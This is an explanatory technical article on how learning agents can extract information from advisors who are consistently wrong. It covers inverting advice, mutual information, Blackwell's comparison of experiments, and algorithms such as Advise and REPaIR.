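# Learning from Advisors Who Are Consistently Wrong

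## What counts as a consistently wrong advisor

A consistently wrong advisor gives recommendations that are mistaken more often than chance would make them. These recommendations can still be useful to a learner if the errors follow a pattern. Learning from such advisors is a problem in machine learning and statistics, and work on it comes from reinforcement learning, crowdsourced labelling (where many strangers tag the same images or sentences) and research on reputation in online markets.

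In a game with two doors, a prize lies behind one of them, with equal odds in every round, and an advisor names the empty door nine times in ten. A learner who follows the advice wins about 10 rounds in 100, and a learner who ignores it and guesses wins about 50. A learner who always picks the door the advisor didn't name wins about 90, as many as it would win by following an advisor who was right nine times in ten.

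The learner has to discover what kind of advisor it has, but this doesn't take many rounds if it sees behind the doors after each one. Suppose the advisor names the empty door in 18 of the first 20 rounds. Someone flipping a coin would be wrong at least that often in only about one of every 5,000 such runs.

### The agent and its advice

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called the agent, learns a task through trial and error. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lays out the standard vocabulary. The agent is in some state (the position of the pieces on a board, say), picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal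 is to find the policy that collects the most reward over the long run, where a discount factor γ makes later reward count for less.

Many agents do this by estimating an action value, Q(s, a), which is the discounted total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent shifts its estimate for the latest action towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the best action in the next state. The door game has one state, two actions, and a reward of 1 for the prize and 0 otherwise. Without an advisor, the agent has nothing to learn in this game, because the prize moves at random.

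An advisor is any source outside this loop that recommends actions or judges them. It can be a person, a sensor, a program or another model. Advice before an action is a recommendation ("go left"), which Najar and Chetouani class as guidance. Advice after an action can be evaluative feedback, which judges the action right or wrong. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of TAMER, a training framework in which a person watches the agent and answers yes or no to what it does. An advisor can also state a preference between two stretches of behaviour, and the agent then infers a reward function from many of these comparisons.

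With two actions, an agent can invert a false recommendation as easily as a false judgement, but with four actions the recommendation is harder to invert. If an advisor who is always wrong recommends an action, the agent can rule it out but still has three to choose from. If the same advisor condemns an action the agent has tried, that action was the correct one.

Most systems never reverse an advisor's signals, because the designer fixes in advance what each signal means. Fixing the meanings lets an agent act on advice at once. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* that treating an advisor as just another part of the environment handicaps the agent, which would then have to learn from scratch what "left" and "right" mean. But with the door advisor, the built-in meaning is false, so the handicapped agent would do better. It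 would treat "left" as a mere sound, notice which door led to a reward after hearing it, and learn the reversal by trial and error.

### Five kinds of advisor

Reliability is the probability that a recommendation or judgement is correct. A reliable advisor is correct more often than chance, which is 1/K when there are K equally likely actions. Bignold and colleagues describe accurate advice as a common assumption of the methods they review, and list ways it can fail. People may answer late, so the agent attaches their advice to the wrong state. Rules can be too broad and cover cases that should be exceptions, advice can go out of date, and a trainer may try to sabotage the agent.

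A noisy advisor makes recommendations that are unrelated, or only weakly related, to the correct action. In the robustness experiments of *Ask-AC* (2022), the system passes on the advisor's action with probability p and a random action otherwise. If the underlying advisor is perfect and the random action is drawn uniformly from K actions, the advice is correct with probability p + (1 − p)/K, which never falls below the 1/K expected from random guessing. Such an experiment can show that a method tolerates useless advice, but not how it copes with an advisor who is right less often than random guessing.

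A consistently wrong advisor is right less often than chance and has an error pattern stable enough to learn. The error pattern is the probability of each recommendation given the correct action and, where it matters, the situation. Two probabilities describe the door advisor's pattern: the advisor says "left" one time in ten when the prize is on the left, and nine times in ten when it is on the right.

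Other advisors are wrong only in some situations. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learning deteriorated significantly when an agent in a simple, threat-free game received the seemingly harmless rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), specialist trainers succeed from the usual starting point but know little about states off their own route. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, modeled annotators (people who label data) whose accuracy depends on the item in front of them. An overall average hides this kind of advisor. Someone who is always right by day and always wrong by night scores 50% on the doors, the same as a coin flip, yet a learner who keeps separate tallies for day and night can win every round.

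A strategically deceptive advisor chooses its advice for the effect on the listener. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) studies buyers who ask other buyers about sellers, and considers an advisor who colludes with one of the sellers. Such an advisor does best by rating every other seller informatively and inflating its partner's rating. What the learner has inferred about the advisor from those other ratings then misleads it about the partner. Regan and colleagues expect the damage to be small if many other advisors rate the same seller, which is reasonable as long as most of them are not colluding too.

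Advice can also shift when the advisor isn't acting strategically. In *AdviSD* (2026), the advisor is a model in training that advises large language models and learns from the failures that follow. Each update changes its advice and therefore the failures it learns from next.

### Low reliability and low informativeness

Raykar and Yu's *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* uses two numbers to describe an annotator who labels items 0 or 1. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct label when the truth is 1, and specificity is that probability when the truth is 0. If the two add up to exactly 1, the annotator is as likely to answer 1 when the truth is 0 as when it is 1, so the label carries no information. The paper therefore scores annotators by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which is 0 for someone who labels blindly and 1 for someone who is always right or, because of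 the square, always wrong.

Applied to the doors, the score and the reliability come apart:

| Advisor | Correct when prize is left | Correct when prize is right | Reliability, doors equally likely | Reliability, prize on the right 9 times in 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "right" | 0 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
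| Wrong nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |

The advisor who always says "right" is usually correct in a game where the prize is usually on the right, but gives the learner no information beyond what they could get by counting where the prizes appear. The advisor who is wrong nine times in ten has the lowest reliability in the table but ties for the best score.

Raykar and Yu tested the score on 500 items and 30 simulated annotators: ten good ones, ten who labelled at random and ten who flipped their labels. The ten random annotators ranked lowest. The top twenty places were a mix of good annotators and flippers, with one flipper in third place.

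With more than two options, an advisor who is right no more often than a random guesser can still be informative. Suppose there are three doors, and an advisor tells the truth about door 1 but always mixes up doors 2 and 3. The advisor is right a third of the time, but a learner who knows about the mix-up always chooses correctly. Informativeness is how much a recommendation reduces uncertainty about the correct action, measured in bits.

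### Honest mistakes and stable lies

Nothing so far depends on why the advisor is wrong. Regan and colleagues give an example in which the learner cannot tell why. A buyer has dealt with one seller ten times and received the goods on time nine times. An advisor rates the same seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer's model, BLADE, learns that "unsatisfied" from this advisor goes with punctual delivery. When the advisor then reports being satisfied nine times out of ten with a seller the buyer has never tried, BLADE infers that this seller is usually late. The advisor may be lying, or it may care only about the condition of the goods, and the sellers who pack carefully happen to ship late. BLADE receives the same ratings and makes the same inference in both cases.

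Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, also ignore motive in their model of image labelling. Each labeler has an expertise value that runs from minus to plus infinity. A labeler at the negative extreme tells the two classes apart perfectly but always gives the wrong one, "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". The paper calls every labeler below zero adversarial, though the term is misleading for someone who misread the instructions.

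Inferring annotators' motives from their labels is generally unreliable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers over what a spammer is. Rothwell and colleagues hold that spammers act intentionally, to finish quickly, while Raykar and Yu attribute random labels to skipped instructions or automation. Gadiraju and colleagues add that genuine annotators can fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

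Why an advisor is wrong affects what they are likely to do next. An advisor who misunderstood the instructions may stop giving wrong advice once somebody explains them, and one who is lying may change tactics on noticing that the lies no longer work. The advisor's past record may not show which to expect.

### Follow, discard, discount or reinterpret

Suppose the learner in the door game follows the advisor with probability w and guesses otherwise, so that it wins with probability 0.5 − 0.4w. Always following the advisor (w = 1) wins one round in ten, and discarding the advice (w = 0) wins half. Discounting the advice, which means giving it less weight without changing its direction, gives a win rate between these two, so it can't raise the learner above one half. If w can be negative, with w = −1 meaning that the learner always takes the other door, the same formula gives a win rate of up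 to 0.9.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each advisor a trust value that can be positive or negative, and learn it from the advisor's preferences between behaviours. In their model, the probability that advisor k prefers behaviour i to behaviour j is σ(αₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), where R is the total reward of a behaviour, αₖ is the trust value and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When αₖ is positive, the advisor tends to prefer the better behaviour. When it is near zero, the preferences are close to random, and when it is negative, the advisor tends to prefer the worse behaviour. They criticise methods that filter out bad advisors for discarding information that could be recovered by inverting those advisors' preferences.

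The responses differ in how much the learner must know. To follow the advisor, the learner needs grounds to believe that the advisor's judgement is better than its own. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows what can happen without such grounds, using a standard test in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Agents that kept and reused every recommendation did well for a few episodes, but then the wrong recommendations accumulated until the car could no longer gather speed.

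Discounting advice requires a rough idea of how often the advisor is right. Another agent in the same work initially took the recommended action only 80% of the time, so it could still find the correct action through its own value estimates. But such an agent may do worse than a fully obedient one when the advice is perfect.

A learner that discards advice only has to judge that the advice is not worth having, but it needs some basis for that judgment. Regan and colleagues describe an earlier reputation system, BRS, that drops any rating far from the majority's, on the assumption that the majority is right.

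Reinterpreting means using the learned error pattern to infer the correct action from the recommendation, and it demands the most of the learner. With two options it reduces to reversing, but the learner must still at least know the direction of the error. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope show how much depends on that knowledge in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*. They split every opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose a listener's trust in an advisor is 0.1 belief, 0.8 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the advisor endorses a claim with 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. If distrust means that the advisor does not know the truth, the listener ends up with 0.91 uncertainty about the claim, which is close to having heard nothing. If it means that the advisor reports the opposite of a real opinion, the listener ends up with 0.65 disbelief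 and thinks the claim is probably false.

Jøsang and colleagues advise using the second rule only when the situation makes it plausible. The door game supports their caution. If an advisor is in fact right nine times in ten, a learner who ignores the advice wins 40 fewer games in 100 than one who follows it, and a learner who reverses the advice wins 80 fewer. With more than two options, a recommendation has no single opposite, so the learner needs to know the pattern of errors for each recommendation.

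Reinterpretation depends on three conditions. First, the advice has to vary with the correct answer. If the advisor says "left" in every round, the word carries no information about which door is correct. Second, the learner has to be able to find out how the advice relates to the correct answer. This requires an anchor, which is either evidence the learner trusts independently of the advisor, such as an observed reward or a verified answer, or an assumption that can take the place of such evidence. If the doors stay shut, the learner can't tell an honest advisor from a reversed one, even after a hundred rounds of "left" and "right". Third, the relation has to persist. If the advisor becomes right nine times in ten from round 101 on, a learner that keeps choosing the opposite door will lose nine rounds in ten.

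## How much information wrong advice carries

In the door game, a learner who knows that its advisor is wrong nine times in ten wins as often as one whose advisor is right nine times in ten. Information theory can measure how much information advice carries, and the amount is the same for these two advisors. The same measure applies to advisors with messier errors and to games with more than two options. We assume for now that the learner already knows the error pattern, since estimating it is a separate problem.

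### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the correct action X measures how uncertain the learner is about it. If action x is correct with probability P(x), then

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over all the actions and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely doors, 2 bits for four equally likely actions, and log₂ K bits for K of them. If the prize is on the right nine times in ten, entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the learner already has a good idea of where to look.

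A recommendation R changes these probabilities. The conditional entropy H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the learner has heard the recommendation, averaged over all recommendations according to how often each one comes up. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R).

*Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) calls this quantity information leakage and uses it to measure how much a buyer can learn from the reports of other buyers, who may be dishonest. Leakage is zero only when the report is independent of the truth. The formula has no term for whether the report is correct, so a lie can carry as much information as an honest report.

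### Two actions

Let the advisor in the door game be wrong with probability p, whichever door hides the prize. After the advisor says "left", the prize is on the right with probability p and on the left with probability 1 − p. The learner's remaining uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and it is the same after "right". The learner started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the advice carries 1 − H(p) bits.

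Engineers call this set-up the binary symmetric channel, a line that flips each transmitted bit with a fixed probability. *Channel Capacity* (Roweis, 2005) derives the same H(p) as the uncertainty about the line's output when its input is known.

Replacing p with 1 − p swaps the two terms of H(p) and leaves their sum unchanged. The information is therefore symmetric about p = 0.5:

| Advisor is wrong | Information (bits) | Best response | Wins in 100 rounds |
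|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | Reverse | 100 |
| 80% | 0.278 | Reverse | 80 |
| 60% | 0.029 | Reverse | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | Either | 50 |
| 40% | 0.029 | Follow | 60 |
| 20% | 0.278 | Follow | 80 |
| 0% | 1 | Follow | 100 |

As an advisor's error rate approaches 50%, the information in the advice falls faster than the learner's extra wins. An advisor who is wrong 60% of the time gives the learner 10 more wins per 100 rounds than guessing would, while one who is wrong 80% of the time gives 30 more. But the first advisor's advice carries only about a tenth as much information as the second's. Weak advice can still add up. If 25 advisors are each wrong 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a learner who picks the door that fewer of them named wins about 85 rounds in 100.

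### Four actions

Reversing wrong advice works with two doors because ruling out one leaves only the other. Suppose instead that a robot at a junction can go north, east, south or west, and each direction is equally likely to be correct.

One advisor always names one of the three wrong directions, picked at random. The robot can rule out that direction, but the other three remain equally likely, so its uncertainty falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The advice carries log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits and raises the robot's chance of success from 25% to 33%.

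Another advisor always names the direction one step clockwise from the correct one. It is also wrong every time, but a robot that knows the pattern can turn each recommendation back by one step, so "east" means north and "south" means east. This advice carries the full 2 bits, and the robot always succeeds.

An advisor who says "north" at every junction is correct a quarter of the time, more often than either of the other two, but its advice carries no information, like that of the advisor who always says "right" at the doors.

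If an advisor is right with probability q and otherwise picks one of the three wrong directions at random, the advice carries 2 − H(q) − (1 − q) log₂ 3 bits. This is 2 bits if the advisor is always right, but only 0.415 bits if the advisor is never right, and zero if the advisor is right a quarter of the time. An advisor who wants to reveal nothing must therefore sometimes tell the truth. Wang and colleagues make this point with a card game. The deck has one ace, one king and one queen, and Alice, who holds the king, asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies and he answers "queen", Alice knows that he has the ace, because his lie rules out the queen and her own hand rules out the king.

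Without that sort of help, an advisor who names random wrong options becomes less informative as the number of options grows. With ten options, the advice carries log₂(10/9) = 0.152 bits and raises the chance of choosing correctly from 10% to 11%.

Machine-learning researchers have trained programs on complementary labels, each of which names a class that an item does not belong to. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits, each labeled with a randomly chosen wrong digit. The classifiers correctly identified about 91% of new images when there were four digits to tell apart, and between 56% and 59% when there were ten. Some of that drop would occur with correct labels too, because ten digits are harder to tell apart than four.

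Both results are far above the 33% and 11% that a single label would allow, because the classifier learns from many similar images. Different pictures of a 3 have different wrong labels, and over hundreds of pictures those labels include every digit except 3.

A learner with complementary labels cannot compute the usual penalty, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, because it does not know the correct answer. It needs a substitute penalty with the same average. For K classes, the substitute is K − 1 if the classifier chooses the class that the label rules out, and 0 otherwise. The label never rules out the correct class, so a correct choice always has a penalty of 0, while a wrong choice matches the ruled-out class one time in K − 1 and so has an average penalty of 1. The same factor of K − 1 appears in the method of Ishida and colleagues.

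*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) measures the difficulty of learning from corrupted labels by the ratio of the largest substitute penalty to the largest ordinary one. By this measure, learning from random wrong labels with four classes is three times as hard as learning from correct ones. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the learner needs nine times as many labels for the same guarantee, though it may need fewer in practice. The ratio is 1 for the clockwise advisor because the learner can turn every wrong label into the correct one and then train as usual.

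### From a table of errors to an action

Real advisors are rarely this regular. The general method starts from a table with the probability of each recommendation for each correct action. Here is an invented one for the junction:

| Correct direction | Says "north" | Says "east" | Says "south" | Says "west" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| East | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
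| South | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| West | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the four directions are equally likely, this advisor is right 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. To interpret a recommendation r, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

P(a | r) = P(a) P(r | a) / Σ P(a′) P(r | a′),

where P(a) is the probability that action a is correct before any advice, and the sum runs over all four actions a′. In words, the robot goes down the column for the recommendation it heard, multiplies each entry by the prior probability of that row, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all mistakes are equally bad, it takes the action with the highest result.

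When the advisor says "north", the correct direction is east with 60% probability, so the robot goes east. When the advisor says "east", the robot goes north. When the advisor says "south", all four directions remain equally likely. When the advisor says "west", the correct direction is south with 50% probability and west with 33%, so the robot goes south. Overall, the robot succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 20% if it obeyed the advisor and 25% if it guessed.

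The best response also depends on the prior probabilities. Suppose west is correct 40% of the time and each of the other directions 20%. The advisor's habits, and so the table, haven't changed, but after "west" the robot should now go west, because west has a 50% chance of being correct and south has 37.5%. A fixed rule such as "when this advisor says west, go south" would be wrong here.

BLADE, the reputation model of Regan and colleagues, uses the same rule, with a seller's properties in place of correct actions. It computes a probability for every possible property instead of settling on one, so ratings that are only weakly related to the truth shift its estimates only slightly. Random ratings have no influence, like the word "south" at the junction, so the buyer doesn't need a separate filter to remove them.

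### Relabelling and merging

Suppose a faulty translation swaps the words "north" and "east" before they reach the robot. This swaps two columns of the table, so the robot swaps its responses to those words and succeeds as often as before. Reversing an advisor's advice in the door game undoes the same kind of swap.

Merging recommendations, however, can lose information. If the robot's software stores both "north" and "east" as "north or east", the new column is 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The robot can no longer tell when to go north and when to go east, and its success rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. Merging is harmless only when the two columns are proportional, because both words then leave the robot with the same probabilities.

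A learner can also lose information by splitting a message into parts. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) lets people name several wrong classes for the same item. With four equally likely classes, ruling out two gives 1 bit and ruling out three gives 2. One of the paper's methods splits each set of wrong classes into single labels so that existing techniques can handle them. It worked well, but methods that treated each set as a whole did better.

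The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general theory behind these cases. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, Ann is a more informative advisor than Ben if a learner who listens to Ann can match anything it could achieve by listening to Ben. This standard is demanding because it must hold for every possible set of actions and payoffs.

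Ben's advice is a garbling of Ann's if someone could imitate it by taking Ann's recommendations and renaming, merging or randomly altering them, without any further knowledge of the correct action. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of Blackwell's theorem in which Ann is at least as useful as Ben in every decision problem exactly when Ben's advice is a garbling of hers.

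Half of the theorem is easy to see, because a learner with access to Ann can garble her advice and then act as it would have acted on Ben's. The converse is much harder to prove. It states that if one advisor is at least as useful as another in every problem, the second's advice must be a garbling of the first's. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two possible states of the world, such as the two doors. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the general result that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

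Suppose in the door game Ann is wrong 90% of the time and Ben is right 80% of the time. Reversing Ann's advice makes it right 90% of the time. Randomly flipping one in eight of the reversed answers would lower that to 80%, making them statistically identical to Ben's. So a learner who knows both error patterns should choose Ann, even if one door is more likely to hide the prize or hides a bigger one.

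Many pairs of advisors have no such ranking. When the four directions are equally likely, the advisor in the junction table provides 0.33 bits, and the advisor who names a random wrong direction provides 0.415 bits. Yet the robot finds the correct direction 50% of the time with the first advisor and 33% with the second. The second advisor is better if the direction the robot was looking for instead holds a trap it has to avoid. This advisor never names the trap's direction, so the robot can always avoid the trap by going where it is told. With the first advisor, the robot's best strategy avoids the trap only 87.5% of the time.

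### Advisors who are right only in some situations

If half the rounds are by day and half by night, the advisor who is always right by day and always wrong by night says "left" half the time, whichever door hides the prize, so the mutual information between the advice and the prize's location is zero. The time of day alone gives no information about the location either, but the advice and the time together determine it. In symbols, I(X; R) = 0 but I(X; R | S) = 1 bit, where S is the situation (here, day or night).

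Blackwell's theory explains how this is possible. The recommendations "left, by day" and "left, by night" have opposite meanings, and a learner who ignores the time treats them as the same.

The learner doesn't need to observe the situation perfectly. Suppose it can't see the sky and relies on a clock that shows day or night correctly 80% of the time. If it follows the advice when the clock shows day and reverses it when the clock shows night, it wins whenever the clock is correct. The advice and the clock together carry 0.278 bits, as much as advice from an advisor who is wrong 80% of the time.

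A good average can hide the same problem. If 70% of the rounds take place by day, the advisor is right 70% of the time, and a learner who knows only this will follow the advice in every round, winning 70 in 100 but losing every round at night. With an accurate clock, the learner could reverse the advice at night and win the other 30 as well. The information would rise from 0.12 bits to 1 bit.

Splitting the record by situation helps only if the error pattern differs between situations. If the advisor is wrong 80% of the time both by day and by night, a learner who keeps a separate table for each gets 0.278 bits from each recommendation, the same as with one table, and has fewer rounds from which to estimate each table.

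### Information that changes no decision

Advice can be informative and still be useless for a decision. In the version of the door game where the prize is on the right nine times in ten, a learner who always opens the right-hand door wins 90% of the rounds. Suppose it also has an advisor who is wrong nine times in ten. When the advisor says "left", the probability that the prize is on the right rises to almost 99%. When the advisor says "right", the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, because the advisor is wrong as often as the prize is on the right. The advice carries 0.21 bits of information, but the learner still can't do better than to open the right-hand door every time, which wins the same 90% of rounds.

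Course notes from MIT show how to calculate the value of a signal. The learner works out the best expected payoff after each possible signal, averages these payoffs according to how often each signal occurs, and subtracts the best expected payoff without a signal. If the same action is best after every signal, the average equals that action's expected payoff without a signal, so the difference is zero. Advice therefore has value only if at least one recommendation changes the learner's choice.

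The stakes can change that. If a prize is worth 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the learner should open the left-hand door when the advisor says "right". This raises the learner's average payoff from 0.90 to 1.08 per round, although the advisor and the odds haven't changed.

Slightly informative advice is especially likely to change nothing. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, discuss a 1984 result by Radner and Stiglitz that the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. The door game shows the effect when the prize is on the right 70% of the time. A learner who always opens the right-hand door wins 70 times in 100. An advisor who is wrong 60% or 70% of the time adds nothing to that total, but one who is wrong 80% of the time adds 10 wins, and one who is wrong 90% of the time adds 20.

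With equal odds there is no such threshold, because the learner starts out indifferent between the doors and even slight evidence decides its choice. In that game, the first 0.029 bits add 10 wins in 100, while the step from 0.278 bits to a full bit adds 20. Each percentage point in the advisor's error rate above 50 adds one win in 100. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) finds more generally that whether information has diminishing returns depends on how one measures its amount.

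In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the signal that carries more bits is less useful. The world is in state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One action yields a payoff of 1 in state 1, another yields 1 in state 2, and all other payoffs are 0. A learner can consult one of two signals. The first carries 0.31 bits and allows an expected payoff of 1/2. The second carries 0.66 bits but allows an expected payoff of only 3/8, which the learner could get without any signal by always betting on state 1. Much of the second signal's information is about whether the world is in state 0, where both actions yield 0.

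## Learning when to reverse right-or-wrong feedback

The calculations so far assumed that the advisor's error pattern was known. An agent usually has to estimate it, which is easiest when the advisor only says "right" or "wrong" after each action. The simplest model then describes the whole pattern with one number, the probability C that a judgement is correct. Most experiments on this problem use small video games and simulated advisors, with the game's rewards as the anchor.

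### The Advise algorithm

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced an algorithm called Advise in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Advise treats each judgement of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action is good. Earlier methods turned these judgements into bonuses and penalties, and the designer had to guess how large to make them.

Suppose an action is as likely to be good as bad, and the advisor has called it right r times and wrong w times. The probability of these judgements is C^r (1 − C)^w if the action is good and (1 − C)^r C^w if it is bad. When Bayes' rule combines the two, only the difference Δ = r − w matters:

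P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If an action has three more approvals than condemnations, Δ = 3. With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is good is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985. With C = 0.2, it is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.512) = 0.015. The formula therefore reverses a bad advisor's judgements without a separate rule. At C = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the feedback.

But the agent has to know C. If it assumes 0.8 and the true value is 0.2, it will be 98.5% sure that an action is good when the action is almost certainly bad. More feedback makes this worse, because the agent multiplies the odds that the action is good by four after each further approval, when it should divide them by four.

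Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one best action, so approval of one action counts against the others. An action's feedback score becomes C^Δ × (1 − C)^S, where S is the sum of the other actions' Δ values. The agent multiplies each action's score by the probability its own policy gives that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose an agent with four actions gives one of them a probability of 10% and the others 30% each. An advisor with C = 0.2 then labels the 10% action wrong three times. The scores favour that action over each of the others by 64 to 1, and its probability rises to 88%.

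Griffith and colleagues argue that enough feedback will reveal the best policy whenever C differs from 0.5, including when the advisor is usually wrong, but their experiments only used values of 0.55, 0.8 and 1. In simplified versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, Advise learned about as fast as, or faster than, an agent without feedback, while three older methods sometimes fell well behind.

Griffith and colleagues also gave the agent wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. When it assumed 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than without an advisor. When it assumed 1, it learned faster than with the correct value. They concluded that a slight overestimate is best, but warned that overestimates can lead to bad policies when feedback is rare. Their rule is safe only for advisors known to be right more often than not. An agent that overestimates a C of 0.8 still follows the advice, as it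 should, but one that assumes 0.6 when the true value is 0.4 will follow advice it should reverse.

Advise counts judgements separately for each state, which is impractical when an agent rarely sees the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore trained a neural network to generalise from the feedback. As C approaches 0, their training objective becomes the usual one with every label flipped. But they too supplied C in advance, and their simulated advisors were right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time.

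### Estimating the advisor's reliability

An agent can't simply count an advisor's correct judgements, because it doesn't yet know which actions are best. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, solve this with expectation-maximisation. This standard statistical method alternates between guessing the hidden facts and using those guesses to re-estimate the unknown number. For one action in one state, it works as follows:

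1. Set C to 0.5.
2. Calculate P₁, the probability that the action is the best one, by combining the agent's own policy with the feedback as Advise does. P₀ = 1 − P₁ is the probability that it isn't.
3. Re-estimate C as (P₁h⁺ + P₀h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻), where h⁺ is the number of approvals and h⁻ the number of condemnations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

The more likely an action is to be the best one, the more Step 3 treats approval of it as correct and condemnation of it as incorrect.

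Suppose an advisor has approved an action four times and condemned it once, but rewards have led the agent to give the action only a 10% probability of being right. At C = 0.5 the feedback has no effect, so P₁ is 0.1 and the new estimate of C is (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) / 5 = 0.26. With C at 0.26, the approvals count against the action. P₁ drops to 0.005, and C drops to 0.20 and stays there.

The agent then averages these estimates over the states it visits to get a single C for each advisor. An estimate gets more weight if the advisor has given more feedback in that state, and if the agent's action values there are large, whether positive or negative. These action values start at zero, so states where the agent hasn't yet learned anything from rewards have no influence.

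When there are several advisors, the agent multiplies their scores. On a logarithmic scale, each approval adds log(C / (1 − C)) to the evidence for an action. This term is 1.39 for an advisor with C = 0.8, zero for one who guesses (C = 0.5), and −1.39 for one with C = 0.2. It is a signed trust value, like the one that Hosseini and colleagues learn for each advisor.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in Pac-Man on a 5×5 grid, where the player gains 500 points for eating all the pellets and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. They simulated the advisors by having a program that had already mastered the game judge about a fifth of the agent's moves, then flipping some of its judgements at random. In one test, eight advisors had values of C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games, the agent's estimates of C converged to the true values, and the agent learned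 faster than one without advisors or one that assumed C = 0.8 for every advisor.

They also ran the test with one advisor at a time. The further C was from 0.5, the faster the agent learned, and advisors with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 were almost equally useful. Information theory predicts this symmetry when there are two possible answers, and the agent achieved it without knowing C in advance. When the agent instead assumed that C was 0.8, advisors with other values severely damaged its learning.

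*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version in which the advisors were sensors. A wristband chose between a low-power and a high-power way of recognising its wearer's activity, and motion sensors and cameras around the house provided feedback on its choices. With this feedback, the wristband learned faster and achieved a better balance between accuracy and battery use.

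A single value of C can't describe an advisor who is reliable in some situations and wrong in others. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for each group of states, but they did not test this.

### Judging each piece of feedback by its results

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) introduces REPaIR, an algorithm for learning from such advisors. It keeps, discards or reverses the feedback for each state and action separately, without an overall estimate of the advisor's reliability.

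REPaIR remembers the highest total reward of any episode (one complete attempt at the task) in which the agent took a given action in a given state. Call this Rmax(s, a). It places this total on a scale between the lowest and highest such totals so far:

x = (Rmax(s, a) − min Rmax) / (max Rmax − min Rmax).

The trust in an approval is x, and the trust in a condemnation is 1 − x. REPaIR keeps the feedback if trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower one, and discards it otherwise. Suppose the totals range from −10 to 90 and the best episode containing some action earned 86, so x = 0.96. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, REPaIR keeps an approval of this action and reverses a condemnation, which has a trust of 0.04.

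In this example, the agent ends up with "right" whichever word the advisor used. Those two thresholds mirror each other, so the advisor's opinion never affects the final label. The label is "right" if x is at least 0.95 and "wrong" if x is at most 0.05, and there is no label in between. With other thresholds, the agent accepts some opinions unchanged, but it still bases every reversal on rewards it has already seen. Yamagata's agent, by contrast, can learn from familiar states that an advisor is usually wrong, then reverse that advisor's judgements in a state it has no information about.

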